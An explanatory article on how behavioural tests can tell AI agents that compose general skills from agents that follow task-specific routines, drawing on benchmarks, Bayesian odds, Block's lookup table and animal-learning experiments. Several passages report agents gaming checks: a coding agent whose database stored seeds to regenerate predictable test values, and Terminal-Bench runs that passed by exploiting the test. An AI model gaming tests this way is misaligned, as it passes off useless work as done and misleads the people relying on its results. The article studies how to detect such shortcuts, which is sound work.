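# Telling skill composition from task-specific routines in AI agents by their behaviour

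## Skills, routines and benchmark scores

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, through tools, files or web pages, to finish a task such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic checks, and report the share of tasks that each agent passes. Two agents with the same share may work in quite different ways. One may combine general abilities that it could reuse elsewhere (skill composition), while the other may follow procedures that fit only the tasks it has met (task-specific routines). The difference matters for work outside the benchmark, because skill composition carries over to new tasks and routines mostly do not. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the model inside a commercial agent, so they try to tell the two apart by changing the task or the agent's equipment and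 observing which results change.

### From a run to a score

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, list the harness's parts as prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers, which read commands out of the model's output. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, describes the harness as a loop of three procedures. The first assembles the text the model will see, the second carries out the model's chosen action and stores the result, and the third determines when to stop. On this definition, an agent is one model paired with one harness, and a benchmark score applies to the pair. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma at the end.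 A strict parser registers a failed call while a lenient one repairs it, so the same output fails under one harness and succeeds under the other.

A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's environment. For example, an agent may end a trajectory by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

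*cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, defines a task by an environment, its starting state, an instruction in ordinary language, and a verification function that takes the trajectory and the final state and returns a score. In most benchmarks that score is 1 or 0. For example, SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that worked before. The success rate is the average of these scores over all tasks.

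Agents that behave differently can have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of passing any task on any attempt, while another always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both have a success rate of 75%. But if each task is run three times, the first agent passes all three attempts on only about 42% of the tasks (0.75 cubed), compared with 75% for the second.

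### The graph of a task

A skill is a procedure that takes an input, gives an output, and works in more than one task. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) write a skill as a function f from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. For a training experiment on models, they represent a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and each arrow passes an output to the node that needs it. A node's input consists of the outputs from its incoming arrows and any details the task supplies at that point. The arrows never form a loop, so there is always some order in which to do the work.

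Their running example is a binary search tree, a way of storing numbers in which everything to the left of a number is smaller and everything to the right is larger. The skill is insertion, which takes a tree and a number and returns a larger tree. To build a tree from the list 1, 2, 3:

1. Insert 1 into an empty tree. It becomes the top.
2. Insert 2 into the result. It is larger than 1, so it goes to the right.
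3. Insert 3 into that result. It is larger than 1 and larger than 2, so it goes to the right of both.

The graph has three nodes in a row. The local details are the numbers, and the arrows show where the tree is passed next. For the list 2, 1, 3, the same skill produces a differently shaped tree, with 2 at the top and 1 and 3 beneath it. A model that had only memorised the finished tree for 1, 2, 3 could not produce this second tree.

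He and colleagues distinguish three shapes of graph. The tree above is a single-skill chain, where one skill repeats. Such a chain gets harder as it gets longer, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. If errors are independent, a skill that works 99% of the time succeeds thirty times in a row only about 74% of the time.

In a multi-skill chain, the steps still follow one another, but the skill changes. For example, starting from the list [1, 2, 3] and counting positions from zero, inserting 4 at position 2 gives [1, 2, 4, 3], deleting the item at position 0 gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The agent has to switch between skills and apply each one to the list as the previous step left it.

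In a branch-merge graph, some outputs feed several later steps, or some steps need several earlier outputs. One example, used by He and colleagues, is the segment tree, which can store the sums of progressively longer stretches of a list. For the list 4, 1, 3, 5, the left half sums to 5, the right half sums to 8, and a last step adds them to get 13. The agent can sum either half first, but it must keep that result while it works on the other. Office tasks often have this structure. In one task from *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the agent reads the participants of a training session from a spreadsheet, creates a calendar event for each, and emails each of them the details. The graph branches because both the calendar and email steps use the list of names. If the email has to state a time that the agent set in the calendar, the branches merge at the email step, which then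 needs both the names and the calendar output.

Skill composition is solving a task by passing the output of one skill to another, including in combinations the agent has not met before. The ability to handle new combinations makes composition valuable because chains of skills can far outnumber the kinds of handover they contain. Ten skills allow 100 kinds of handover from one skill to the next, but 100,000 different chains of five steps. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) prove a similar result for written reasoning, which they treat as a path through a graph of permitted next steps. If training examples are random paths, the expected number of examples needed before all but a fraction ε of the paths consist entirely of steps already seen is at most the number of steps in the graph divided by ε. The number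 of paths can be vastly larger than this bound. In their experiments, transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on as little as one path in a hundred billion could reproduce more than 95% of the paths.

### Routines, and the ground in between

A task-specific routine is a procedure that succeeds on particular tasks but does not carry over to new combinations of their parts. Suppose two agents are told to write the total of the unpaid invoices below a table. One composes skills to find the "status" column, select the rows marked unpaid, add up their amounts and write the sum. The other follows a task-specific routine that adds cells D3, D7 and D8, because those happen to hold the unpaid amounts in this file. Both agents write the same number in the same cell, so both pass a check of the finished file. If a fourth invoice becomes unpaid, only the first agent's procedure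 still gives the right total.

In *SpreadsheetBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier spreadsheet benchmarks for testing each solution on a single file, because solutions "tailored to the specific spreadsheet" could pass. They collected 912 instructions from questions on Excel forums and had annotators alter the data, usually to make three files per instruction, with attention to awkward cases such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. A solution passes only if it is right on every file.

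This catches the agent with the fixed cell addresses but misses a script that always looks for the status in column C, since the three files share a similar layout. Such a script is broader than the first routine but narrower than a procedure that reads the headings. Composition and routine are best understood as two ends of a scale, with most real procedures somewhere between them.

A routine can also be the sensible choice. Recorded mouse clicks miss their targets when a window moves or a layout changes. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *EchoPath*. Their software stores a successful run with a picture of each button, finds the button again on the current screen, and allows new text in fields marked as changeable. The same stored run can update a different client's record, but its sequence of clicks stays fixed, and if that sequence no longer fits, the model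 has to plan again. On repeated tasks, this cut the median number of tokens used (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by more than 90%.

Nadgir and colleagues argue for a similar scale inside the model, with pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as "two ends of a spectrum". They trained a small model to solve equations and varied how often it wrote down the current equation as it worked. It needed fewer examples to become accurate when it wrote the equation down after every operation, though an error in a written equation tended to spread into the next steps. If it never wrote the equation down, its written working was no better than answering straight away. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) points to another intermediate case, in language models without an agent's harness. Trained skills there seem to become compatible with the particular skills they were combined with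 in training, so they would be reusable only in those combinations.

Some benchmarks allow a routine that their designers did not intend. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores in which the agent receives descriptions of its surroundings and, at each turn, a list of allowed actions. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the list of actions alone is enough for perfect play. An agent could therefore win every game without using the descriptions.

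### Skills as abilities and skills as files

The word "skill" has two easily confused senses in this field. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean an ability of the model, such as calculation or debugging. The dependency graph requires this sense.

In the other sense, a skill is a written file. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a document named SKILL.md, with instructions and sometimes scripts. The harness shows the model the name and description of every installed skill at the start, and the model opens the full document only when a task seems to need it. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill, which has separate instructions for filling in forms and a script that extracts a form's fields. Anthropic published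 the format as an open standard in December 2025.

The two senses overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the subject, gives each written skill a name, parameters and a return type, which makes it similar to a function in the dependency graph. But a skill file may also contain a routine for one form in one office, and a model may be able to calculate without any file on calculation. The format is meant for reuse but does not guarantee it, and *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examines 138,000 of these files to find what prevents it. People can also change a skill file without altering the model or the harness code, as *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) points out, but they cannot remove an ability from a model as cleanly.

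Skill files are convenient for ablation, which means removing one component of a system to see whether performance depends on it. SkillsBench, one of the benchmarks examined in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), compares results on 84 tasks without skill files, with curated files, and with files the agent generated itself.

A matched pair is two versions of a task that differ in only one respect. Zhao and colleagues ran the same tasks at two screen resolutions, first 1920×1080 and then 1600×900, so that an agent could not succeed in the second run just by replaying stored click positions. Zhu and colleagues compare this kind of control to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air constant and change only the wing.

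Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Questions from public forums are obviously at risk, so Ma and colleagues tried to reduce contamination by rewording the questions, changing the data and moving the tables to other cells.

### What a pass mark discards

A pass-or-fail score leaves out much about the result itself, as well as how the agent reached it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured how much by re-scoring released runs from eight benchmarks and rerunning part of one. Their clearest example comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, in which one task requires the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a threshold, and discards the measurement. Eighteen of the 89 tasks work like this.

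Dong and colleagues changed the tests of 13 such tasks to print the quantity, then ran each of four models three times on every task. Three of the models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were statistically tied on passes and fails. All their runs passed a portfolio-optimization task, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task of recovering a neural network, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

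Raising the pass mark does not cure this. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and by contest score its top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups. With a pass mark at the level of the median human contestant the ten become a single group, although nearly half of all runs beat that human. With the mark at the contest winner's level, some separation returns at the top, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead. For a valid solution with measured quality J, the score is

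log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 3. If the baseline is the original speed and the reference solution doubles it, a twofold speedup scores 1, a fourfold speedup 2, and an eightfold speedup or anything better 3.

The remedy needs a quantity to grade, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The problem there is noise, because adjacent agents in the top ten are at most 1.4 percentage points apart, while stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs. The extra credit also did not help on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass and fail still separate the leading models. With three runs per task, the re-run gives stronger evidence of large gaps on single tasks than of an overall order among the tied models.

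Making the quantity visible incidentally exposed two runs of the fourth model, GPT-5.3 Codex, that had passed by exploiting the test. Most routines would be harder to detect, since a tenfold speedup can come from well-combined skills or from a trick that works on one query.

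## Why a success rate does not reveal how an agent works

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI coding agents to write such databases from scratch. In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, the agents produced a version roughly six times faster than before. It passed the correctness checks, which compare the bytes the database returns with the bytes last written. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads.

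The benchmark calculated each test value from its key and a small seed, and the agent had worked out how. Its program stored a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The program was fast because the seeds were small enough for the whole data set to fit in memory. Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told the story at a conference. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes it as the case of a database that had stopped storing data, although the program did store the seeds. It would have been useless to a real customer, because nobody can recalculate a customer's address from a seed.

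The checks missed this because a program that stores values and one that recalculates them return the same bytes. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to two separate gaps. Nobody had written down that a database must store whatever its users supply, and the test values were predictable, unlike real data. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values, so that no formula can reproduce them, and restarting the program during the test to see whether it recovers its data.

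### The argument from equal scores

Success rates in general have the same problem. A success rate records outcomes on a fixed set of tasks and does not measure performance on other tasks.

Different mechanisms can produce the same outcomes. The database is one example, and *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives another from science. A coding agent tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts, and in 4 of 8 with two other leading models, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right. That reasoning failed when conditions changed.

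If two mechanisms would produce the same outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about software that learns to predict human verdicts on programs. Such software could match every verdict so far and still disagree with people on the next case.

The argument applies only to explanations that predict the same score. A success rate of 90% rules out an agent that guesses at random or lacks a skill most of the tasks need, but it does not distinguish between mechanisms that can reach 90%.

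*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this problem compositional underdetermination, meaning that success on compositional tasks fits several incompatible explanations of how an agent works. The paper lists five places where it arises: how the agent plans, calls tools, retrieves information, represents state (the current situation), and combines safety constraints.

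When an agent rebooks a passenger after a cancelled flight, the new ticket does not show how the agent did it. The agent might plan by comparing connections, or repeat a common itinerary. It might pick the booking tool for what the tool does, or because it usually uses that tool third. It might look up the fare rules or recall them from training. It might keep track of which seats are gone, or try seats until one works. It might apply a spending limit and a privacy rule together, or follow one fixed restriction that happens to satisfy both.

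The paper describes the gap using behavioural equivalence classes, which are groups of systems that behave alike whatever their inner differences. It argues that a claim of compositionality needs behavioural evidence paired with diagnostic evidence. It proposes a minimum diagnostic for each kind of place where composition occurs, and a reporting standard that existing benchmarks could adopt. The standard connects tests of new combinations with evidence from inside the model and with checks on safety constraints. A diagnostic can help only if the rival explanations predict different results for it.

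### Twelve old pairs and eight new ones

Suppose an office agent has to fetch data from one of five sources and report it in one of four formats. Each source needs its own fetching skill, and each format needs its own reporting skill. Any fetching skill works with any reporting skill, so there are 20 possible pairs. A benchmark tests 12 of these pairs, which together include all nine skills.

The agent could be a composer, which has the nine skills and joins them as needed, or a script agent, which stores 12 scripts, one for each pair in the benchmark. Both pass each of the 12 pairs 90% of the time.

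Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the agent is a composer, divided by its probability if the agent is a script agent. On the 12 benchmark pairs, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Both ratios equal 1, so an observer who starts at even odds is still at even odds after 12 runs or 12,000. More runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate, to within about two percentage points after 1,000 runs, but both agents have the same rate. Repeated runs can separate agents that differ in consistency, but these two have the same success rate on every pair.

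The eight unused pairs are different. The composer should pass 90% of them, as before. The script agent has no script for them and passes only 20%, when an old script happens to fit. Each pass now multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. For seven passes and one failure, the likelihood ratio is

4.5⁷ × 1/8 ≈ 4,700.

Eight runs on new pairs therefore favour the composer by about 4,700 to 1. Six passes out of eight would favour it by about 130 to 1, and five by less than 4 to 1. Four passes would favour the script agent by about 10 to 1.

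The calculation assumes that the eight results are independent. If all eight pairs ended in a chart, one general charting script might pass them all, and eight passes would be little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that the agent has all nine skills, since a failure might otherwise come from a missing skill rather than an inability to combine skills.

The pairs must also be new to the agent. If the other eight pairs had leaked into its training data, it might have 20 scripts and pass them as often as a composer would, which would return the likelihood ratio to 1. The figure of 4,700 compares the composer with one particular rival, so it is not evidence against rivals that nobody has listed. Researchers have applied the same design to real agents by joining familiar web tasks into new ones.

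### Simplicity

One might skip testing the new pairs because a composer is the simpler explanation. It needs only nine skills instead of 12 scripts, and the difference grows quickly. With 50 fetching skills and 50 reporting skills, a composer can handle as many tasks as 2,500 scripts. Kim (2025), in *What does it take to convince ourselves*, a talk on compositionality, calls this the "What else could it be?" argument and grants that someone with strong enough prior beliefs could find it sufficient. Kim adds that people seem readier to accept it for humans than for language models, even when the behaviour is similar.

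In Bayes' rule, simplicity belongs in the prior odds, which are set before seeing the evidence. It may justify starting at 10 to 1 in favour of the composer, but passing the 12 old pairs any number of times would not change those odds, or the odds of a sceptic who starts at 1 to 10. Seven passes on the eight new pairs would take someone who starts at 10 to 1 to about 47,000 to 1 and the sceptic to about 470 to 1, so both would strongly favour the composer.

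A search for high scores also does not reliably produce the simplest mechanism. If a database returns the right values, the simplest explanation is that it stored them, but the coding agent in the Berkeley experiment found a more elaborate method because that method ran faster.

Kim recommends testing rival explanations directly. Kim, Hayley Ross and Kate Davidson asked language models about combinations such as "fake crowd". A fake professor is not a professor, but a fake crowd is still a crowd if it consists of paid actors, though probably not if it consists of dummies. Capable models drew conclusions much like people's, and did about as well on word pairs that never occur together in C4, a large collection of web text, as on other pairs. That makes memorisation unlikely, although a pair missing from C4 could have appeared elsewhere in a model's training data.

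The researchers then built a program that judged each new pair by analogy with known examples. Its answers explained only 12% of the variation in a language model's answers on the same pairs. Kim concludes that analogy is not the core mechanism. This rules out one of the main alternatives to composition, but it does not show that composition is the mechanism.

### Does only behaviour matter?

A user might object that the mechanism is irrelevant as long as the agent delivers the right report. Kim partly agrees that using a memorised response is fine if it is a good one. People also recall common phrases such as "I don't know" without assembling them word by word. But Kim wants the agent to be able to compose a response when no memorised one fits.

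McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, define compositional behaviour by a model's outputs, without reference to mechanism. A model that gives correct outputs for the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, must also give the correct output for the whole. For example, a model that gives correct routes from X to Y and from Y to Z should also give a correct route from X to Z.

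This position requires more testing than a benchmark provides. The composer and the script agent behave differently on eight of the 20 pairs, which the benchmark score leaves out. The script agent fails by McCurdy and colleagues' definition because it can handle the parts in other combinations but can't handle the new combinations. Someone who cares only about results still has to predict them on untried tasks, and knowing the mechanism helps.

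### Block's lookup table

A deeper objection is that a large enough lookup table could pass any finite set of tests. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made this argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say.

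The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It would have a sensible reply to anything the judge typed, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

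Block extends the argument beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera, with a limited number of dots in each picture. Such eyes could receive only a finite number of sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. If this is right, even knowing how a system would behave in every situation does not settle whether it is intelligent.

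The obvious difficulty with Block's machine is its size. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition.

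The size of the table needed to pass a test helps a tester judge which explanation is probable. Suppose that, after the agent is finished, a tester draws 50 chains at random from the 100,000 five-step chains that ten skills allow. A table that covers a share c of the chains, and never fails on those it covers, passes all 50 with probability c⁵⁰. To have a 5% chance of passing, it must cover about 94% of the chains, which takes about 94,000 scripts. If the chains had ten steps, it would need more than nine billion. Passing the 50 tests therefore makes a table very implausible, though it does not rule one out.

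Other philosophers reject Block's argument itself. Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), argues that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block also mentions a smaller machine, which is a more serious problem for testers. It combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program looked for key words and responded to "father", for example, with a stock question about the speaker's father. A few such tricks can cover many cases, so the argument from size does not rule this machine out. A tester has to think of the trick and find a case where it fails.

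### What behavioural tests can establish

McCurdy and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on compositionality. Most accepted the behavioural definition, but they were split on whether current behavioural methods are enough to test a model against it.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour can refute a claim of composition but cannot establish one. They rank three kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: accuracy on a benchmark, behaviour under controlled changes to the task, and recovery of the rules from the model's internal computations.

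They applied the first two levels to small neural networks trained on many practice episodes, a method Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had used to argue that standard networks can generalise systematically. Each episode gives the network 14 examples from an invented language, in which nonsense words stand for colours and function words repeat or rearrange them. The network must then translate new phrases. A transformer trained this way translated 95.2% of the benchmark's new phrases correctly, but 178 of the 200 benchmark languages used a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training.

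Willkomm and colleagues then gave the transformer examples of two functions, f, which reverses the order of its inputs, and g, which preserves it. They tested it on phrases that apply f, then g, then f again. The transformer answered both the inner and outer parts correctly in 98.8% of cases when they were posed as separate questions, but it translated none of the full phrases correctly. About 80% of its answers to the full phrases matched the result of applying f three times, a task it handled perfectly.

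This is strong evidence that the network does not compose systematically. The phrases were no longer than those in training, the rule forms were familiar, and the network could reproduce every example it had received. Large commercial models may compose much better than this small one, but the result shows that a system can score 95% on a composition benchmark and still fail completely at combining two rules it can use separately.

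Failures also need careful interpretation. Kim holds that a failure on a new example shows that the system did not use the hypothesised procedure for that example. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that a system may have the right internal representations but be unable to use them, much as a distracted child may fail a test of something they understand. An agent can also fail because a strict parser rejects a correct tool call. Testing the parts of the task separately removes much of this doubt, because a faulty parser would usually make those tests fail too.

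A pass can mislead too, if the task does not require the ability in question. Vegner and colleagues describe a test of whether animals understand "same" and "different". The animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose which of two other pairs also contains identical shapes. Researchers took success as a sign of reasoning about relations until later experiments showed that some animals were responding to entropy, roughly the amount of variety in a set of items. Vegner and colleagues therefore also want evidence from inside the model.

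Behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent composes skills, because there might always be an unlisted explanation that would produce the same results. It can sometimes be enough if the standard is high odds against every rival explanation anyone can name. Looking inside the model is difficult too because, as Kim notes, it requires a much more precise hypothesis about the machinery, which is often hard to state even for very simple tasks.

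### Is it a false choice?

Skill and routine are ends of a scale rather than strict alternatives, which makes the test more demanding. Consider a half-composer that can combine about half of the new pairs and falls back on old scripts for the rest. Its average pass rate on new pairs is 55%, midway between the full composer's 90% and the script agent's 20%. A result of seven passes out of eight is about 4,700 times as likely for the full composer as for the script agent, but only about 7 times as likely as for the half-composer. Placing an agent on the scale therefore requires testing many more new combinations than telling the two ends apart.

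A benchmark score cannot establish where a system belongs on a scale of compositionality. Willkomm and colleagues make this objection to a proposed "compositionality continuum", whose proponents placed networks like Lake and Baroni's high on the scale because of their benchmark results.

Whether a procedure counts as a routine also depends on the task it is used for. In another run, Liu and colleagues' agents wrote a fast database for a recorded sequence of requests to Meta's caches. Such databases normally use a hash function to turn any key into a storage location. The agents derived the location directly from the key instead, which worked because the keys in the recording were closely packed whole numbers. With text keys, different entries would have collided and the database would have returned wrong data.

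Liu and colleagues treat this code as a hack if the packed numbers are an accident of the test, but as legitimate specialisation if the user's specification guarantees such keys. Anyone who claims that an agent has a skill should therefore state the range of tasks the skill covers.

### Habits that look like planning

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be planning, meaning that it expects a particular food and wants it, or it may be following a habit, because pressing produced food in the past. Both explanations predict the same behaviour.

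Outcome devaluation separates them. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the procedure:

1. The animal learns to press one lever for food of one flavour and another lever for food of a different flavour.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness.
3. The animal returns to the levers, which no longer deliver any food.

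An animal that plans should now avoid the lever that used to give the spoiled flavour. An animal acting from habit should favour neither lever, because it has never had a bad experience after pressing that one. Experimenters withhold the food so that the animal cannot learn from fresh experience which lever to avoid. The second lever serves as a control, because a general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both. Animals usually behave like planners at first, but with long training under suitable conditions they can stop responding to the devaluation.

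Researchers wanted a test they could repeat over many trials, and many adopted the two-step task. On each trial, a participant chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30% of trials the destinations swap. The participant then makes a second choice, which brings either a reward or nothing, and the chances of reward change gradually over time.

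Suppose a participant chooses A, reaches b by the unusual route, and wins a reward. A participant acting on simple habit repeats A because A came before the reward, while one who plans switches to B, the usual way to reach b.

Akam and colleagues simulated both strategies. The planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple habit on 55.8%, so they could be distinguished by their choices from one trial to the next but not by their success rates. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning does not improve performance on this task.

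To make planning worthwhile, Akam and colleagues simplified the task. They cut the unusual transitions to 20%, removed the second choice, and had the two states alternate between an 80% and a 20% chance of reward every 50 trials. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple habit on 59.4%. But the new version also had a regularity that more elaborate habits could exploit.

One of these habits follows four fixed rules. After a reward, it chooses A if the reward was in a and B if it was in b. After no reward, it chooses B if it was in a and A if it was in b. So when an unusual transition leads to a reward in b, it switches to B as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. Its weakness is that its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's choices depend on several earlier trials.

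A second habit is harder to detect. An agent with this habit keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward, and always responds to a given estimate with the same action. In the simplified task, it earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in a very similar way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which strategy better fitted the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while people in the original experiments did about 200 trials. They think most of the human results are probably unaffected by this problem, because the participants knew how the task worked and had little time to form such habits. The risk is greater for animals, which usually train for much longer.

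*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* argues that AI researchers should borrow from the behavioural sciences by using tests that disturb an agent and recover its decision strategy from its actions. The two-step task shows why it is important to list the rival strategies first. Once Akam and colleagues had described the elaborate habits, they could propose defeating them by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to b and B to a. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment with such reversals. Under these conditions, a fixed rule of choosing action B after a reward in b fails about as often as it helps, while a planner can learn the new transitions and carry on.

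## State tracking: two methods with the same accuracy

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation as events change it. An agent that moves appointments or renames files needs it, because the right next step depends on what has already changed. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. Each model learned one of two methods, both of which give the right answers on short sequences. Li and colleagues could tell the methods apart by their errors on longer sequences. They also had access to the models' internals, so they could check their conclusions from behaviour against the computation itself.

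### Following three objects

Suppose three objects stand in the order ABC and four moves follow:

1. Swap the first two. The order becomes BAC.
2. Swap the last two. The order becomes BCA.
3. Swap the first and the last. The order becomes ACB.
4. Swap the first two. The order becomes CAB.

In the experiment, a move can be any rearrangement of the objects, not only a swap. The model reads the list of moves and has to give the order of the objects after each move.

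Any rearrangement can be made from swaps. The number of swaps may vary, but for a given rearrangement it is always even or always odd, which is called its parity. Of the six possible orders, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. A model can find the parity of the final order just by counting the odd moves. The example has four, so the final order must be even.

Parity is easier to compute than the full order because it does not depend on the sequence of the moves. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns ABC into BCA. Making the same swaps in reverse gives CAB, a different order with the same parity. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible orders, from six to three with three objects and from 120 to 60 with five.

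### Why five objects matter

In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington showed that a large family of problems can be translated into the five-object task. These include working out whether a logical expression is true and simulating any machine with a fixed number of states.

The translation of "x and y" shows how this works. It assigns one move to x and another to y, each of which sends all five objects round in a cycle. The full sequence makes x's move, makes y's move, undoes x's move, then undoes y's move. If either statement is false, its move and the undoing of that move are skipped. The other statement's move and undoing then cancel, and the objects end where they began. If both statements are true, all four steps happen, and because the order of the moves matters, suitable cycles leave the objects rearranged.

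With five objects, this final rearrangement can itself be a cycle of all five, so it can represent "x and y" inside a longer expression. With four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves every object in its starting place, so the construction fails. Even if one problem can be translated into another, a model may solve the two differently. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the two methods for other tasks, such as following a situation described in ordinary language.

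### The two methods

A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Following the moves one at a time would take about one layer per move, but the main model in the experiment had 12 layers and had to handle 100 moves. Li and colleagues found no sign of this step-by-step method.

Some models instead combined neighbouring moves in a tree, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. For the four moves above, it works like this:

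1. One layer combines moves 1 and 2. Together they send the first object to the back. It also combines moves 3 and 4, which happen to have the same effect.
2. The next layer combines the two results. Sending the first object to the back twice turns ABC into CAB.

Each further layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 128 moves.

In the other models, early layers computed the parity of the whole sequence at once, which in the example leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as the possible orders. Later layers worked out the remaining information in a tree, much as in the first method, and arrived at CAB.

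Li and colleagues deliberately leave vague how these models combine the remaining information, because the details differed between runs. In the three-object models, the internal representations of the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at the corners of one triangle and the odd orders at the corners of the other. The models differed in which even order sat opposite which odd one.

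### What decides which method appears

Li and colleagues generated one million sequences of 100 moves for both the three-object and the five-object task, and kept a tenth for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, starting from either pretrained or random weights, with up to 12 orderings of the training data.

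Initially identical models trained on the same sequences in a different order sometimes learned different methods. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method if pretrained and the parity-first method if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which method was learned.

Li and colleagues could also steer which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity later learned the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the tree method. Models that started from random weights learned the tree method if they were first trained on artificial documents in which certain moves tended to occur together. Initial training on random sequences had no effect. A model's task and accuracy are therefore not enough to infer its method.

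### Longer sequences as a separating test

The models were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 moves used in training, and then their accuracy fell steeply. For each model, Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, once for the full order and once for parity. Parity can be checked without a separate question because any order the model gives has a parity.

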